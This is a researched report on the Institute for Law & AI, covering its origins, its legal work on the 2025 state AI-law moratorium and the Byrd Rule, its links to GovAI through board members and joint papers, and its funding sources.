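# The Institute for Law and AI and its ties to GovAI, AI safety funders and law schools

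## What is LawAI, and what legal work does it do for AI governance?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a US nonprofit that does legal research on artificial intelligence. It publishes academic articles and short commentaries, advises governments and trains lawyers through paid fellowships. Its legal name, Legal Priorities Inc., comes from its former name, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). LawAI describes itself as an independent think tank with no party affiliation. It has hubs in Washington, DC and Cambridge, England. Its director, Christoph Winter, is also an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge.

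LawAI works alongside GovAI, Open Philanthropy and others in the AI safety governance community, which consists of the think tanks, academics, funders and officials who work on policy for severe risks from advanced AI.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford. It studies AI policy broadly, while LawAI focuses on law. Jonas Freund, who helped start LawAI, now works at GovAI.

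Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so its earlier grants appear under the old name.

### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

LawAI traces its origins to Harvard Law School in 2019, where Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched LPP with help from Freund and Cullen O'Keefe. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* instead dates LPP's start to 2020 and traces it to an idea that came up two years earlier in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The dates are compatible, with an idea in 2018, a small team in 2019, and a public launch in August 2020, when a post on the forum introduced the project. LawAI's own account, however, does not mention the effective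 altruism group.

LPP set out to find which areas of legal research would do the most good. Its agenda ranged from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions, and in 2022 it ran a writing competition on how governments' cost-benefit analysis could account for existential and catastrophic risks. The team then concluded that AI was the most important legal problem of the time and that few people were doing rigorous legal work on it, so it dropped its other topics.

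LPP changed its name to LawAI between late November 2023, when a researcher was still announcing reports on LPP's website, and 7 February 2024, when the organisation advertised a fellowship as LawAI. Those last LPP reports were about advanced AI, so the work had begun to shift before the name changed. The stated purpose has changed too. The forum entry describes LPP's successor as working to "mitigate existential risk and promote the flourishing of future generations". LawAI now states its purpose in terms of security, welfare and the rule of law, which congressional offices of either party can understand without explanation.

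### Three teams and a consulting practice

LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes three research teams. The US Law and Policy team, led by Mackenzie Arnold, works on questions that legislators and agencies already face. It studies what powers regulators have and how they could get better ones. It also studies compute, the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, which governments can detect and count more easily than data or algorithms. The team's other topics include liability and insurance, which penalise harm after it happens instead of setting requirements beforehand.

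The EU Law team focuses on the European Union's AI Act, especially its rules for general-purpose models and how regulators will enforce them. Its main project, with the University of Cambridge, is a legal commentary, a reference work that lawyers use to interpret each provision of a statute. The first chapters came out in early 2026.

Legal Frontiers develops ideas that may not be in any bill yet, such as law-following AI (agents that refuse to act illegally) and Chips for Peace, a framework for governing AI internationally. It is headed by O'Keefe, who previously led a policy team at OpenAI.

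LawAI also consults for governments, universities and companies. It drafts model bills for US legislatures, reviews proposed policy for them and briefs their staff on the law. Winter gave the European AI Office legal advice while it prepared the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

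LawAI's staff, including operations and communications, grew from 20 to 28 during 2025. LawAI expected to grow by another 50% in 2026, to about 42, and was setting up legal entities in the UK and the EU. Its *Research* page now also lists a workstream on a German AI safety and security institute, which did not appear in the annual report.

### What legal research adds

LawAI's US team mostly works on legal questions that general policy groups often leave for later. For example, if a policy group recommends that AI developers report dangerous capabilities to the government, someone has to find out whether an existing statute lets an agency demand those reports, which companies would count as developers, and whether the rule would survive a lawsuit.

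One example of LawAI's work concerns presidential power. In November 2025, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. It proposed a task force to challenge those laws in court and would have let agencies withhold federal grants. In a published analysis, Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, doubted the task force's legal grounds and raised problems with the grant provision. President Trump signed the order on 11 December, and Bullock (2025) judged that the final version was virtually identical in substance and that the same analysis still applied. A reader can accept this legal analysis without supporting state AI laws.

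The order came after Congress had failed to do something similar that summer. That fight depended on Senate procedure and the wording of a broadband statute, and it is the best-documented example of LawAI's legal work.

### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending measures. One clause barred states and localities from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Ending Senate debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the 100 senators, which Republicans did not have, so they used budget reconciliation, a fast track for tax and spending legislation. *The Reconciliation Process*, from the Congressional Research Service, puts the limit on Senate debate at 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass the bill.

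That shortcut is easy to abuse. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 items in one reconciliation bill that were unrelated to its purpose, and the Senate adopted the Byrd Rule, which lets any senator object to a provision as "extraneous". If the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. In practice the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, reviews the text beforehand, and the majority normally follows her advice.

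Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests, of which two mattered here:

- A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, unless it changes the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money.
- A provision is extraneous if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose.

The exception in the first test is narrow. Parliamentarians have treated a term or condition as something essential to deciding how to distribute the money, such as who is eligible for a benefit. If deleting a condition would not change projected spending, it probably does not belong in the bill.

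Gabriel Weil, a law professor and non-resident fellow at LawAI, thought the House text plainly failed the Byrd Rule. The House had placed its ten-year ban on state AI regulation next to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computer systems. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) argued that the ban could not be called a necessary condition of an IT upgrade. He also pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian advised against a minimum wage increase, which would have affected the federal budget far more directly.

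Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause. The new version put $500 million into BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), a $42.45 billion programme that pays states to extend internet access, and made the moratorium a condition of that money. On 21 June the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the new version. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a journalist's account of the fight, reports that even opponents with long Senate experience had not expected her to clear it.

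Cruz presented the scheme as optional because a state that wanted to keep its AI laws could decline the new money. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, read the text differently. One subsection applied the condition only to money that the government "obligated", or legally committed, after the bill became law. But the bill also amended BEAD's general rule on "deobligation", the withdrawal of such commitments, so that the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, with no limit on which funds or when the state had received them.

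A state could therefore accept a small share of the $500 million, break the moratorium by accident, and lose its whole broadband award. Refusing the new money also carried some risk. If Commerce withdrew an old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, awarding it again would count as a new obligation, and the moratorium would apply to it.

On 26 June the same two lawyers wrote a memo on what this meant for the Byrd Rule, and they published it a few days later. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) objected first to the reach into the older $42.45 billion. They did not explain why it broke the rule, but presumably a threat to money that Congress had already committed is not a necessary condition of spending $500 million more.

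Their second objection was that private companies could enforce the moratorium. The text stated that no state taking the money "may enforce" a law regulating AI, and it didn't make loss of the grant the only penalty. The Supreme Court dealt with similar wording in an airline statute in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), and courts have taken such wording to let private parties sue. An AI company could therefore ask a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or raise the moratorium as a defence when the state sued it. A state's promise to the Commerce Department is a condition of a grant, but Arnold and Bullock argued that the Byrd Rule's exception could not also cover lawsuits by companies that have no part in the grant, long after the state has taken the money.

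The memo explained that both faults could be fixed by limiting the penalty to the new money and making it the only penalty. Its claim about the deobligation clause was also a little weaker than in the earlier commentary, which had said the clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all the BEAD money. The memo described this only as the reading a court would most likely adopt. The more cautious version seems right, since Cruz disputed the point to the end and no court ever had to settle it.

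By then the parliamentarian was having second thoughts. She met Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on the night of 25 June, and Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian wanted a rewrite. A source quoted in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) said the problem was uncertainty over which funds the ban applied to. A revised text followed on 27 June. Obsolete interpreted it to mean that a state now risked its full BEAD award only if it took any of the new money.

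Two days later Cruz offered a compromise to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect children and musicians. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed child-safety laws and laws on a person's name, voice and likeness among the exemptions. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary under the same main title, argued that the exemption would probably fail because it covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The comma before that phrase suggested that it limited the whole list of exempt laws, not just the last item, common law. That reading also made more sense, because a body of law as general as common law is unlikely to single out AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn cared about, protects performers from AI imitations of their voices and falls almost entirely on AI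 companies, so the compromise would have left it exposed.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June, later citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Byrd Rule had forced Cruz to redraft the moratorium, but the Senate removed it by an ordinary vote, passing the amendment 99 to 1 before dawn on 1 July.

### Evidence of LawAI's influence

LawAI says it became the "go-to advisor" that June on broadband funding, parliamentary procedure and litigation risk. It also says that it briefed congressional staff and that its memos circulated widely.

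People outside LawAI's circle were using its work at the time, on the points where it claims to have helped, which confirms part of its account. *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* (Cochrane and Fitzhenry, 2025) quoted LawAI's broadband analysis twice, five days before the vote. Both worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and were writing for readers whose senators' votes Cruz needed. Obsolete reprinted LawAI's summary of the Blackburn compromise while the Senate was still voting on amendments.

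It is much harder to show that the work changed the result. MacDonough raised her concerns at a meeting the night before Arnold and Bullock drafted their memo. Their broadband commentary was out by 26 June, when Cochrane and Fitzhenry quoted it, but it may have come too late for that meeting. Others had also found the flaw. Cantwell's office circulated *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, which analyzed the danger to Utah's $317 million award. A Center for American Progress article on the broadband money (2025), written by two technology policy staff at the general think tank, examined the text almost phrase by phrase. Neither document cites LawAI, and both weaken any claim that only a specialist legal institute could have done the job. The private-lawsuit argument appears in neither, which makes it LawAI's most distinctive contribution, but Axios' source said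 the parliamentarian's concern was about the money.

Accounts of the moratorium's defeat mostly credit politics. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, described weeks of pressure from governors and state officials of both parties, and an appeal from parents whose children had died after online harms. In CalMatters (2025), a consumer advocate credited a coalition ranging from the Teamsters union to the National Association of Evangelicals. Cantwell's statement after the vote, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, named Heritage and the Center for American Progress among the opponents. Neither that statement nor Brown and O'Brien's report mentions LawAI. This is weak evidence against LawAI's influence, because congressional staff seldom thank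 the people whose memos they use. Still, the claim that LawAI was central to the debate relies on LawAI's own account, and LawAI does not claim to have changed the vote.

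## How are LawAI and GovAI connected?

Jonas Freund is the clearest link between the organisations. He leads GovAI's Risk Management Team and sits on LawAI's board, and his GovAI and LawAI staff biographies both list the two posts. Researchers from the two organisations have also written several papers together, though some have so many authors that a shared byline is weak evidence of a connection.

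### LawAI's board since 2020

US nonprofits list their officers and directors each year on Form 990, a public tax return. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* covers LawAI's returns for 2020 to 2024, and LawAI's annual report names the board for 2025. Older records list Freund as Jonas Schuett.

| Year | Officers and directors |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Winter (president), Martínez (treasurer), Freund (secretary), O'Keefe, Bradly Condon |
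| 2021 | The same five, until Condon left in April |
| 2022 | Winter, Martínez, Freund, O'Keefe, and Jade Leung from March |
| 2023 | The same five, until O'Keefe and Leung left in September |
| 2024 | Winter, Martínez, Freund (now chair), and Robert Trager from April |
| 2025 | Winter, Martínez, Freund, Trager |

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board makes the final decisions. The directors hire the chief executive, set their pay and can dismiss them. They also approve the budget and make sure the charity sticks to its purpose, but they don't normally choose research topics or edit papers. A chair runs the meetings but usually has one vote, like the other directors. Directors also owe the charity a duty of loyalty, so Freund has to vote for what is good for LawAI even if GovAI would prefer something else.

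LawAI paid Freund nothing in any of the five years of filings. In 2024 it paid Winter $192,500 and Martínez $15,390, which left Freund and Trager as the only unpaid members of the board. Being unpaid probably gives them more influence than their two votes out of four alone. For example, Winter would normally step aside when the board sets his salary, leaving the decision mostly to them. Freund is also a research affiliate, a looser role for scholars employed elsewhere whom LawAI lists as connected to its research.

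Freund was a research fellow at LawAI before he moved to GovAI, according to an older biography, OECD's *Jonas Schuett*. He stayed on LawAI's board afterwards. None of his biographies gives the date of the move, but by autumn 2023 his papers listed GovAI as his affiliation.

It is less clear whether Trager was still at GovAI when he joined LawAI's board in April 2024. On a report published in August 2023, he listed both GovAI and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government as affiliations and gave a GovAI email address. LawAI now describes him as director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the university. If he still held the GovAI post when he joined, people from GovAI filled half of LawAI's board at that point. The filings don't show whether he did, because they don't give directors' outside jobs.

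For the same reason, the filings do not show whether Leung or O'Keefe held a GovAI post while on the board. In July 2023, when both were still directors, they and others co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with GovAI's head of research, Markus Anderljung. The paper is about how governments should oversee the most capable models, and LawAI does not list it among its own. O'Keefe left the board in September 2023 after more than three years as an unpaid director. LawAI's 2024 return lists him as director of research, earning $100,189.

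### Two large papers from 2023

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would need regulators who enforce agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. Certification might also require a country to enforce these bans, so that no member could leave enforcement to others. Similar bodies already oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

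The report lists Trager and Lennart Heim under GovAI and José Jaime Villalobos under the Legal Priorities Project. Most of the other nine authors came from universities or Microsoft.

The proposal only works if countries may legally ban this trade, which a short appendix discusses. World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, if they aren't disguised protectionism. A disputed ban may have to pass a "necessity test", in which trade judges would consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues thought the goal's importance would be easy to establish, but the ban's contribution and the lack of a milder alternative would depend on how governments designed the ban.

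The appendix is unsigned, but Villalobos is its most likely source. He was the only author from a legal research organisation, and a month later he and a LawAI colleague, Matthijs Maas, published a report on international AI institutions. The report containing the appendix has another, smaller link to LawAI, as its first reference for the term "artificial intelligence" is a 2021 Legal Priorities Project working paper by Freund.

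GovAI published *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, with a note that such posts represent their authors' views and not the organisation's.

That autumn, a GovAI-led group addressed whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download and modify. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but they expected this to change for some future models. A developer cannot recall a model once it is public, and users can remove its safeguards or train it further for harmful purposes. Open-sourcing ordinary software helps defenders because many people can find and fix bugs, but flaws in an AI model are harder to fix, and nobody can make users install the corrected version. The group therefore recommended holding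 back some highly capable models, at least at first, and giving outside researchers controlled access instead.

Of the 22 authors, 12 listed GovAI as an affiliation, including Freund and Anderljung. Winter and Mackenzie Arnold listed the Legal Priorities Project. It is hard to tell what the two contributed, since the paper has no separate legal analysis and does not say who did what. Its recommendations mention liability, licensing and fines as ways to enforce safety rules, but leave the "legal feasibility" of such measures to future work, which would suit LawAI.

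GovAI lists the paper among its own publications, and LawAI lists it as its Working Paper No. 2-2023. Comparing the two organisations' output by number of titles would therefore count the paper twice.

### The article on compute thresholds

A better example of joint work is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which has only four authors: Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter. It appeared in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, and LawAI lists it among its 2025 publications. Winter ran LawAI, and Van Arsdale was its research manager in 2024. Heim was at GovAI while the article was in progress. In April 2024 he wrote *(Training) Compute Thresholds* from a GovAI address and named the forthcoming article as one of the works he drew on (Heim, 2024). Pistillo was at Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, by January 2026, but the version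 of the article on LawAI's website does not give the authors' employers.

The article is about how a law meant for dangerous AI models should define which models it covers, preferably before anyone builds them. The law could rely on testing each model for dangerous abilities, but the tests come after the developer has paid to build it, and there is no standard way to run them. A test that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

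Pistillo and colleagues proposed starting with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As developers increase compute along with data and model size, the model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly. Practical abilities are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10²² operations. Some researchers attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

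Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure afterwards because cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip. Since large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without the law having to name them.

Governments had already begun to use such thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

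The article acknowledges the measure's obvious weaknesses. Cheap improvements after training can raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would. Better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months, so a fixed threshold soon misses models it was meant to catch. Some small models for biology or chemistry could be dangerous at any plausible threshold. Pistillo and colleagues concluded that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers reporting and testing but doesn't settle whether a model is safe.

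Two parts of the article are clearly legal work. One concerns how to write a threshold and keep it current. The EU counts all the compute used to make a model before release, including fine-tuning, whereas common estimates count only the final run of the main training stage. The same model could therefore be above or below a threshold depending on the wording. To keep up with better algorithms, Congress could let an agency change the threshold before taking public comments. It could also require reviews at fixed intervals. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, found that agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a deadline.

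The other part covers how compute might matter in court if no threshold exists. Someone who sues a developer for negligence generally has to show that it owed a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. If a company has publicly promised to secure and test its models, the promise might create such a duty, and the scale of training could help a court decide how much security was reasonable. A very large training run might also suggest that the developer should have foreseen serious misuse. A company that advertises a safety policy but doesn't follow it could face a claim for false advertising.

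The point about foreseeability seems the weakest of these. In a lawsuit, the developer's own test results and internal messages would usually be much better evidence of what it expected than a count of operations. The article does treat compute as only one of several factors.

The article does not state who wrote which part. Heim was already publishing on compute, so the other three probably wrote most of the legal sections. GovAI also has its own paper on the subject, *Training Compute Thresholds*, with a title close to that of Heim's 2024 article. It reaches much the same conclusion, that regulators should use compute to find models that need scrutiny, not to decide which precautions those models need. In this case, researchers from the two organisations shared an idea, and LawAI's version developed it for courts and agencies.

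### Auditing, and papers that LawAI lists through its affiliates

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues called for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. They defined four levels of assurance and recommended the first, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of the most capable models. The second involves more access and less reliance on the company's word, and the leading companies should reach it soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

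The paper has 48 authors. Four were at GovAI, including Freund and Anderljung, while O'Keefe was the only one from LawAI. Trager was at the Oxford Martin initiative and Gabriel Weil at Touro University's law school. Brundage works at AVERI, an auditing research institute. The paper is therefore better described as a project of the wider field than as one by LawAI and GovAI. Several recommendations need legal work, such as safe harbours to protect auditors acting in good faith, and an accreditation body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. But Freund and Weil are lawyers too, and a footnote states only that each author contributed writing, research or review to at least one section, so there is no good reason to credit the legal parts to O'Keefe in particular.

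LawAI's publication list also includes work that involved little or no LawAI staff time. Freund's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022), about dividing responsibility for risk inside a company, is on his pages at both organisations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose authors include Heim, Anderljung and O'Keefe, is harder to classify. It came out in February 2024, and LawAI's filing for that year doesn't give the month when O'Keefe joined the staff. Think tanks often list their affiliates' work, and there is nothing improper about it, but it makes the two organisations look closer than their staff's joint research would.

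### The EU code of practice

People from both organisations worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter. Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the code, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*.

The two men already knew each other's work, as both had contributed to the 2023 paper on open-source models. But neither organisation mentions the other in its account of the code, and GovAI does not say which chapters Anderljung worked on. The AI Office needed people who understood both advanced AI and regulation, and there were few of them. That is enough to explain why both men were involved, even if LawAI and GovAI never planned it together.

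### Separate charities with overlapping agendas

LawAI's filings, its annual report and GovAI's staff pages mention no formal agreement, shared budget or joint programme between the two organisations. GovAI is a separate US charity with a British subsidiary. Form 990 requires charities to report any pay their directors receive from "related" organisations, roughly those under common control. LawAI reported none for Freund, who works at GovAI, so it evidently does not consider GovAI related in that sense. LawAI's 2025 annual report names the University of Cambridge as a partner on its AI Act commentary, but mentions GovAI only as Freund's employer.

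These records would not show every possible connection. For example, LawAI earned $151,273 from services in 2024, but a Form 990 doesn't identify customers, so it wouldn't show whether any of that money came from a consulting contract with GovAI.

The two agendas overlap most on compute, liability and the regulation of the most capable models. Unlike LawAI, GovAI also surveys AI researchers and the public, has proposed a rubric for grading companies' safety policies, and designs technical tools such as IDs for AI systems. LawAI spends much of its time on questions that matter mainly to lawyers, like the Byrd Rule or the limits of presidential power, and it trains lawyers to work on them.

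But GovAI also works on legal questions. Freund has a doctorate in law, and GovAI lists his article on Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires risk management for high-risk systems. Anderljung co-wrote a piece on tort law for *Lawfare*, a legal publication. One of his co-authors, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, later wrote LawAI's main article on law-following AI with O'Keefe, Winter and Janna Tay.

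## Who funds LawAI, and how is it tied to other funded policy groups?

LawAI depends almost entirely on donations. Most of what it received in 2024 came from National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that makes grants on behalf of donors it doesn't name in its filings. Open Philanthropy is a confirmed funder, but its three published grants to LawAI total only $279,000. It may have given much more through the Trust, but public records don't show whether it did.

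### Income since 2020

ProPublica takes these totals from LawAI's Form 990s:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

LawAI's early funders included the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, all of which had close links to effective altruism. The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. EA Funds pools donations from people in the movement. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a database page compiled from funders' tax returns, lists $135,000 from Effective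 Ventures in 2021. This is probably the EA Funds grant, because Effective Ventures was then the parent charity of EA Funds.

In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project counted 14 grant applications since late 2019. Ten had succeeded in full, three had succeeded in part, and one was pending. But the organisation needed at least $1.1 million to keep operating at the same size in 2023, and its income that year was lower. Its net assets also fell by about $348,000 more than its deficit explains. The extra drop could reflect a correction to earlier accounts or a promised grant that never arrived, but the summary figures don't include an explanation.

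Income then rose eightfold in 2024, and 98% of it was donations. LawAI spent about a quarter of the money that year and kept the rest, which helped pay for its expansion. It spent $5.1 million in 2025, more than its total income from 2020 to 2023. Staff costs made up about 71% of the 2025 spending. In its annual report, LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors but names none of them.

### Open Philanthropy's three grants

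Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. All three of its published grants to LawAI date from 2023.

The first grant, in February, was $34,000 to look for promising lawsuits in South Asia. *Legal Priorities Project — Litigation Research*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gives animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety as examples of causes those lawsuits might advance. The second grant, in June, was $170,000 that the organisation could spend as it chose, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — General Support*. Open Philanthropy described the organisation's work as legal research on existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats. The third grant was $75,000 for a summer fellowship, and by then Open Philanthropy mentioned only law and advanced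 AI.

The $279,000 is about 3% of the donations LawAI received in 2023 and 2024. There is no public evidence of a later grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### The $5 million from National Philanthropic Trust

Grantable lists National Philanthropic Trust as giving LawAI $4,974,689 in 2024, about 65% of the donations LawAI reported for that year.

The Trust runs donor-advised funds, which let a donor put money into an account, take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The money legally belongs to the Trust once it is paid in, so the Trust makes the grant and reports it under its own name in its tax return. LawAI may well know who recommended the grant, but US charities can leave donors' names out of the public copy of their returns.

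According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, other bodies award the grants it recommends, most commonly Good Ventures and donor-advised funds. National Philanthropic Trust probably paid the grant for the South Asia project. Grantable shows no $34,000 payment from Good Ventures to LawAI, but it does show one of exactly that amount from National Philanthropic Trust in 2023. The amount, recipient and year all match, so a coincidence seems unlikely.

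The $4,974,689 did not necessarily come from Open Philanthropy too, and Open Philanthropy has published no grant to LawAI of anything like that size. The match shows only that Open Philanthropy probably used the Trust once, for a small grant. Many other donors use the Trust. According to National Philanthropic Trust's *The 2024 Annual Report*, its donors recommended more than 130,000 grants to over 41,000 charities in a single financial year. Any of those donors could have chosen LawAI, which Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* recommends to donors as filling a neglected niche and able to use considerably more money.

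GrantWatch's *National Philanthropic Trust* counts 18,583 grants to US organisations in the Trust's return for the year ending June 2024. Grantable's *National Philanthropic Trust* gives the same number for "2024", so the large grant almost certainly belongs to that return. LawAI received only $870,664 in donations in all of 2023, so most of the money must have reached its accounts in 2024, probably by the end of June.

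The $4,974,689 could also be the total of several gifts from unrelated donors. The Trust's donors recommended over 130,000 grants that year, but its return has fewer than 19,000 entries. Much of that difference probably exists because a return can combine all of a charity's grants in one entry and leave out the smallest recipients. The average entry was about $277,000, though, so at least one of those donors probably gave an unusually large amount.

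If Open Philanthropy recommended all the money in this entry, its share of LawAI's donations in 2023 and 2024 rises from about 3% to about 61%. The share might be even higher, because the records don't fully explain where other money came from. Vanguard Charitable, which also runs donor-advised funds, gave $245,000 in 2024. About $2.4 million more of that year's donations is missing from Grantable's list, as is Open Philanthropy's $170,000.

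### Grants to other policy and law groups

Open Philanthropy has published much larger grants to other AI policy groups. The biggest recipient in the table below, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is a think tank that has worked with LawAI.

| Recipient | Published Open Philanthropy funding |
|---|---|
| IAPS, April 2025 | $11,510,081 |
| GovAI, two grants, February 2025 | $2,995,207 |
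| UCLA School of Law, May 2017 | $1,536,222 |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | $846,265 |
| LawAI, three grants, 2023 | $279,000 |
| University of Minnesota, June 2024 | $74,132 |
| Touro University, for Gabriel Weil's research | $19,783 |

According to Longterm Wiki, the smaller of GovAI's two grants was $441,613, for research and for training people who want to enter the field. That grant alone exceeds all of LawAI's published funding from Open Philanthropy, though the comparison is rough because the grants come from different years and may cover different lengths of time.

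The legal grants are more informative about LawAI's position. Open Philanthropy made its UCLA grant two years before Winter and Martínez started their project, so it was already funding legal work on AI before LawAI existed. It has since supported the Vista Institute, which may be a competitor. Good Ventures describes Vista as an academic field-building organisation for AI law and policy, and LawAI also does field-building. The Minnesota grant was for a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Minnesota — Legal Automation Benchmark*.

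Two of the grants went to scholars with ties to LawAI. Open Philanthropy supported Weil's AI governance research through Touro University. It also funded the Governance of AI Lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, run by LawAI research affiliate Noam Kolt. Open Philanthropy's support for LawAI and people tied to it is therefore larger than its grants to LawAI alone, but the universities received this money and LawAI didn't control it.

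### A joint report on emergency hiring

The clearest example of LawAI working with another funded policy group is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report on how the US government could bring in AI experts during a national security crisis. Joe O'Brien and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote it with Shefali Agrawal and Nandini Shiralkar of Cambridge ERA, which runs fellowships for researchers on AI risk, and Mackenzie Arnold and Alexandra Jumper of LawAI. IAPS published the report first, and LawAI reposted it.

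O'Brien and colleagues described seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In one, attackers use AI against critical infrastructure. In another, a military AI system fails and starts an unintended escalation. The government would need specialists within days, but hiring normally takes months, and most of the relevant experts work outside government.

Agencies already have some faster ways to bring in experts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets them borrow people from universities and nonprofits, and other rules let them appoint temporary consultants. But an expert may still have to wait for a security clearance, or may hold shares or a job that creates a conflict of interest. The report's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of specialists who get their clearances in advance and can start work when a crisis begins. Its other recommendations are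 contracts that the government signs beforehand and activates when needed, faster clearances, and better technical recruiting.

Comparing the government's hiring powers suits LawAI's lawyers, and Jumper had worked in the State Department's legal office, but the report doesn't identify who contributed what.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered something very similar, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to create a reserve by law, warned in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that this one has no dedicated funding or statute behind it, so a later president could easily drop it. The article doesn't mention the 2025 report, and there is no evidence that the White House took the idea from that report. Governments have long kept reserves of people for emergencies,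 so several groups could easily have thought of this one independently.

### Staff and fellows who moved

LawAI's people have moved to several of the organisations it works alongside. According to the Legal Priorities Project's report for 2022, Freund left the staff for GovAI that year, and José Jaime Villalobos joined as an international law and policy fellow. Villalobos is now at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute gave LawAI $15,000 in 2024 for research on designing institutions for global governance, a subject Villalobos had worked on at LawAI. The sum is too small to make LawAI dependent on the institute.

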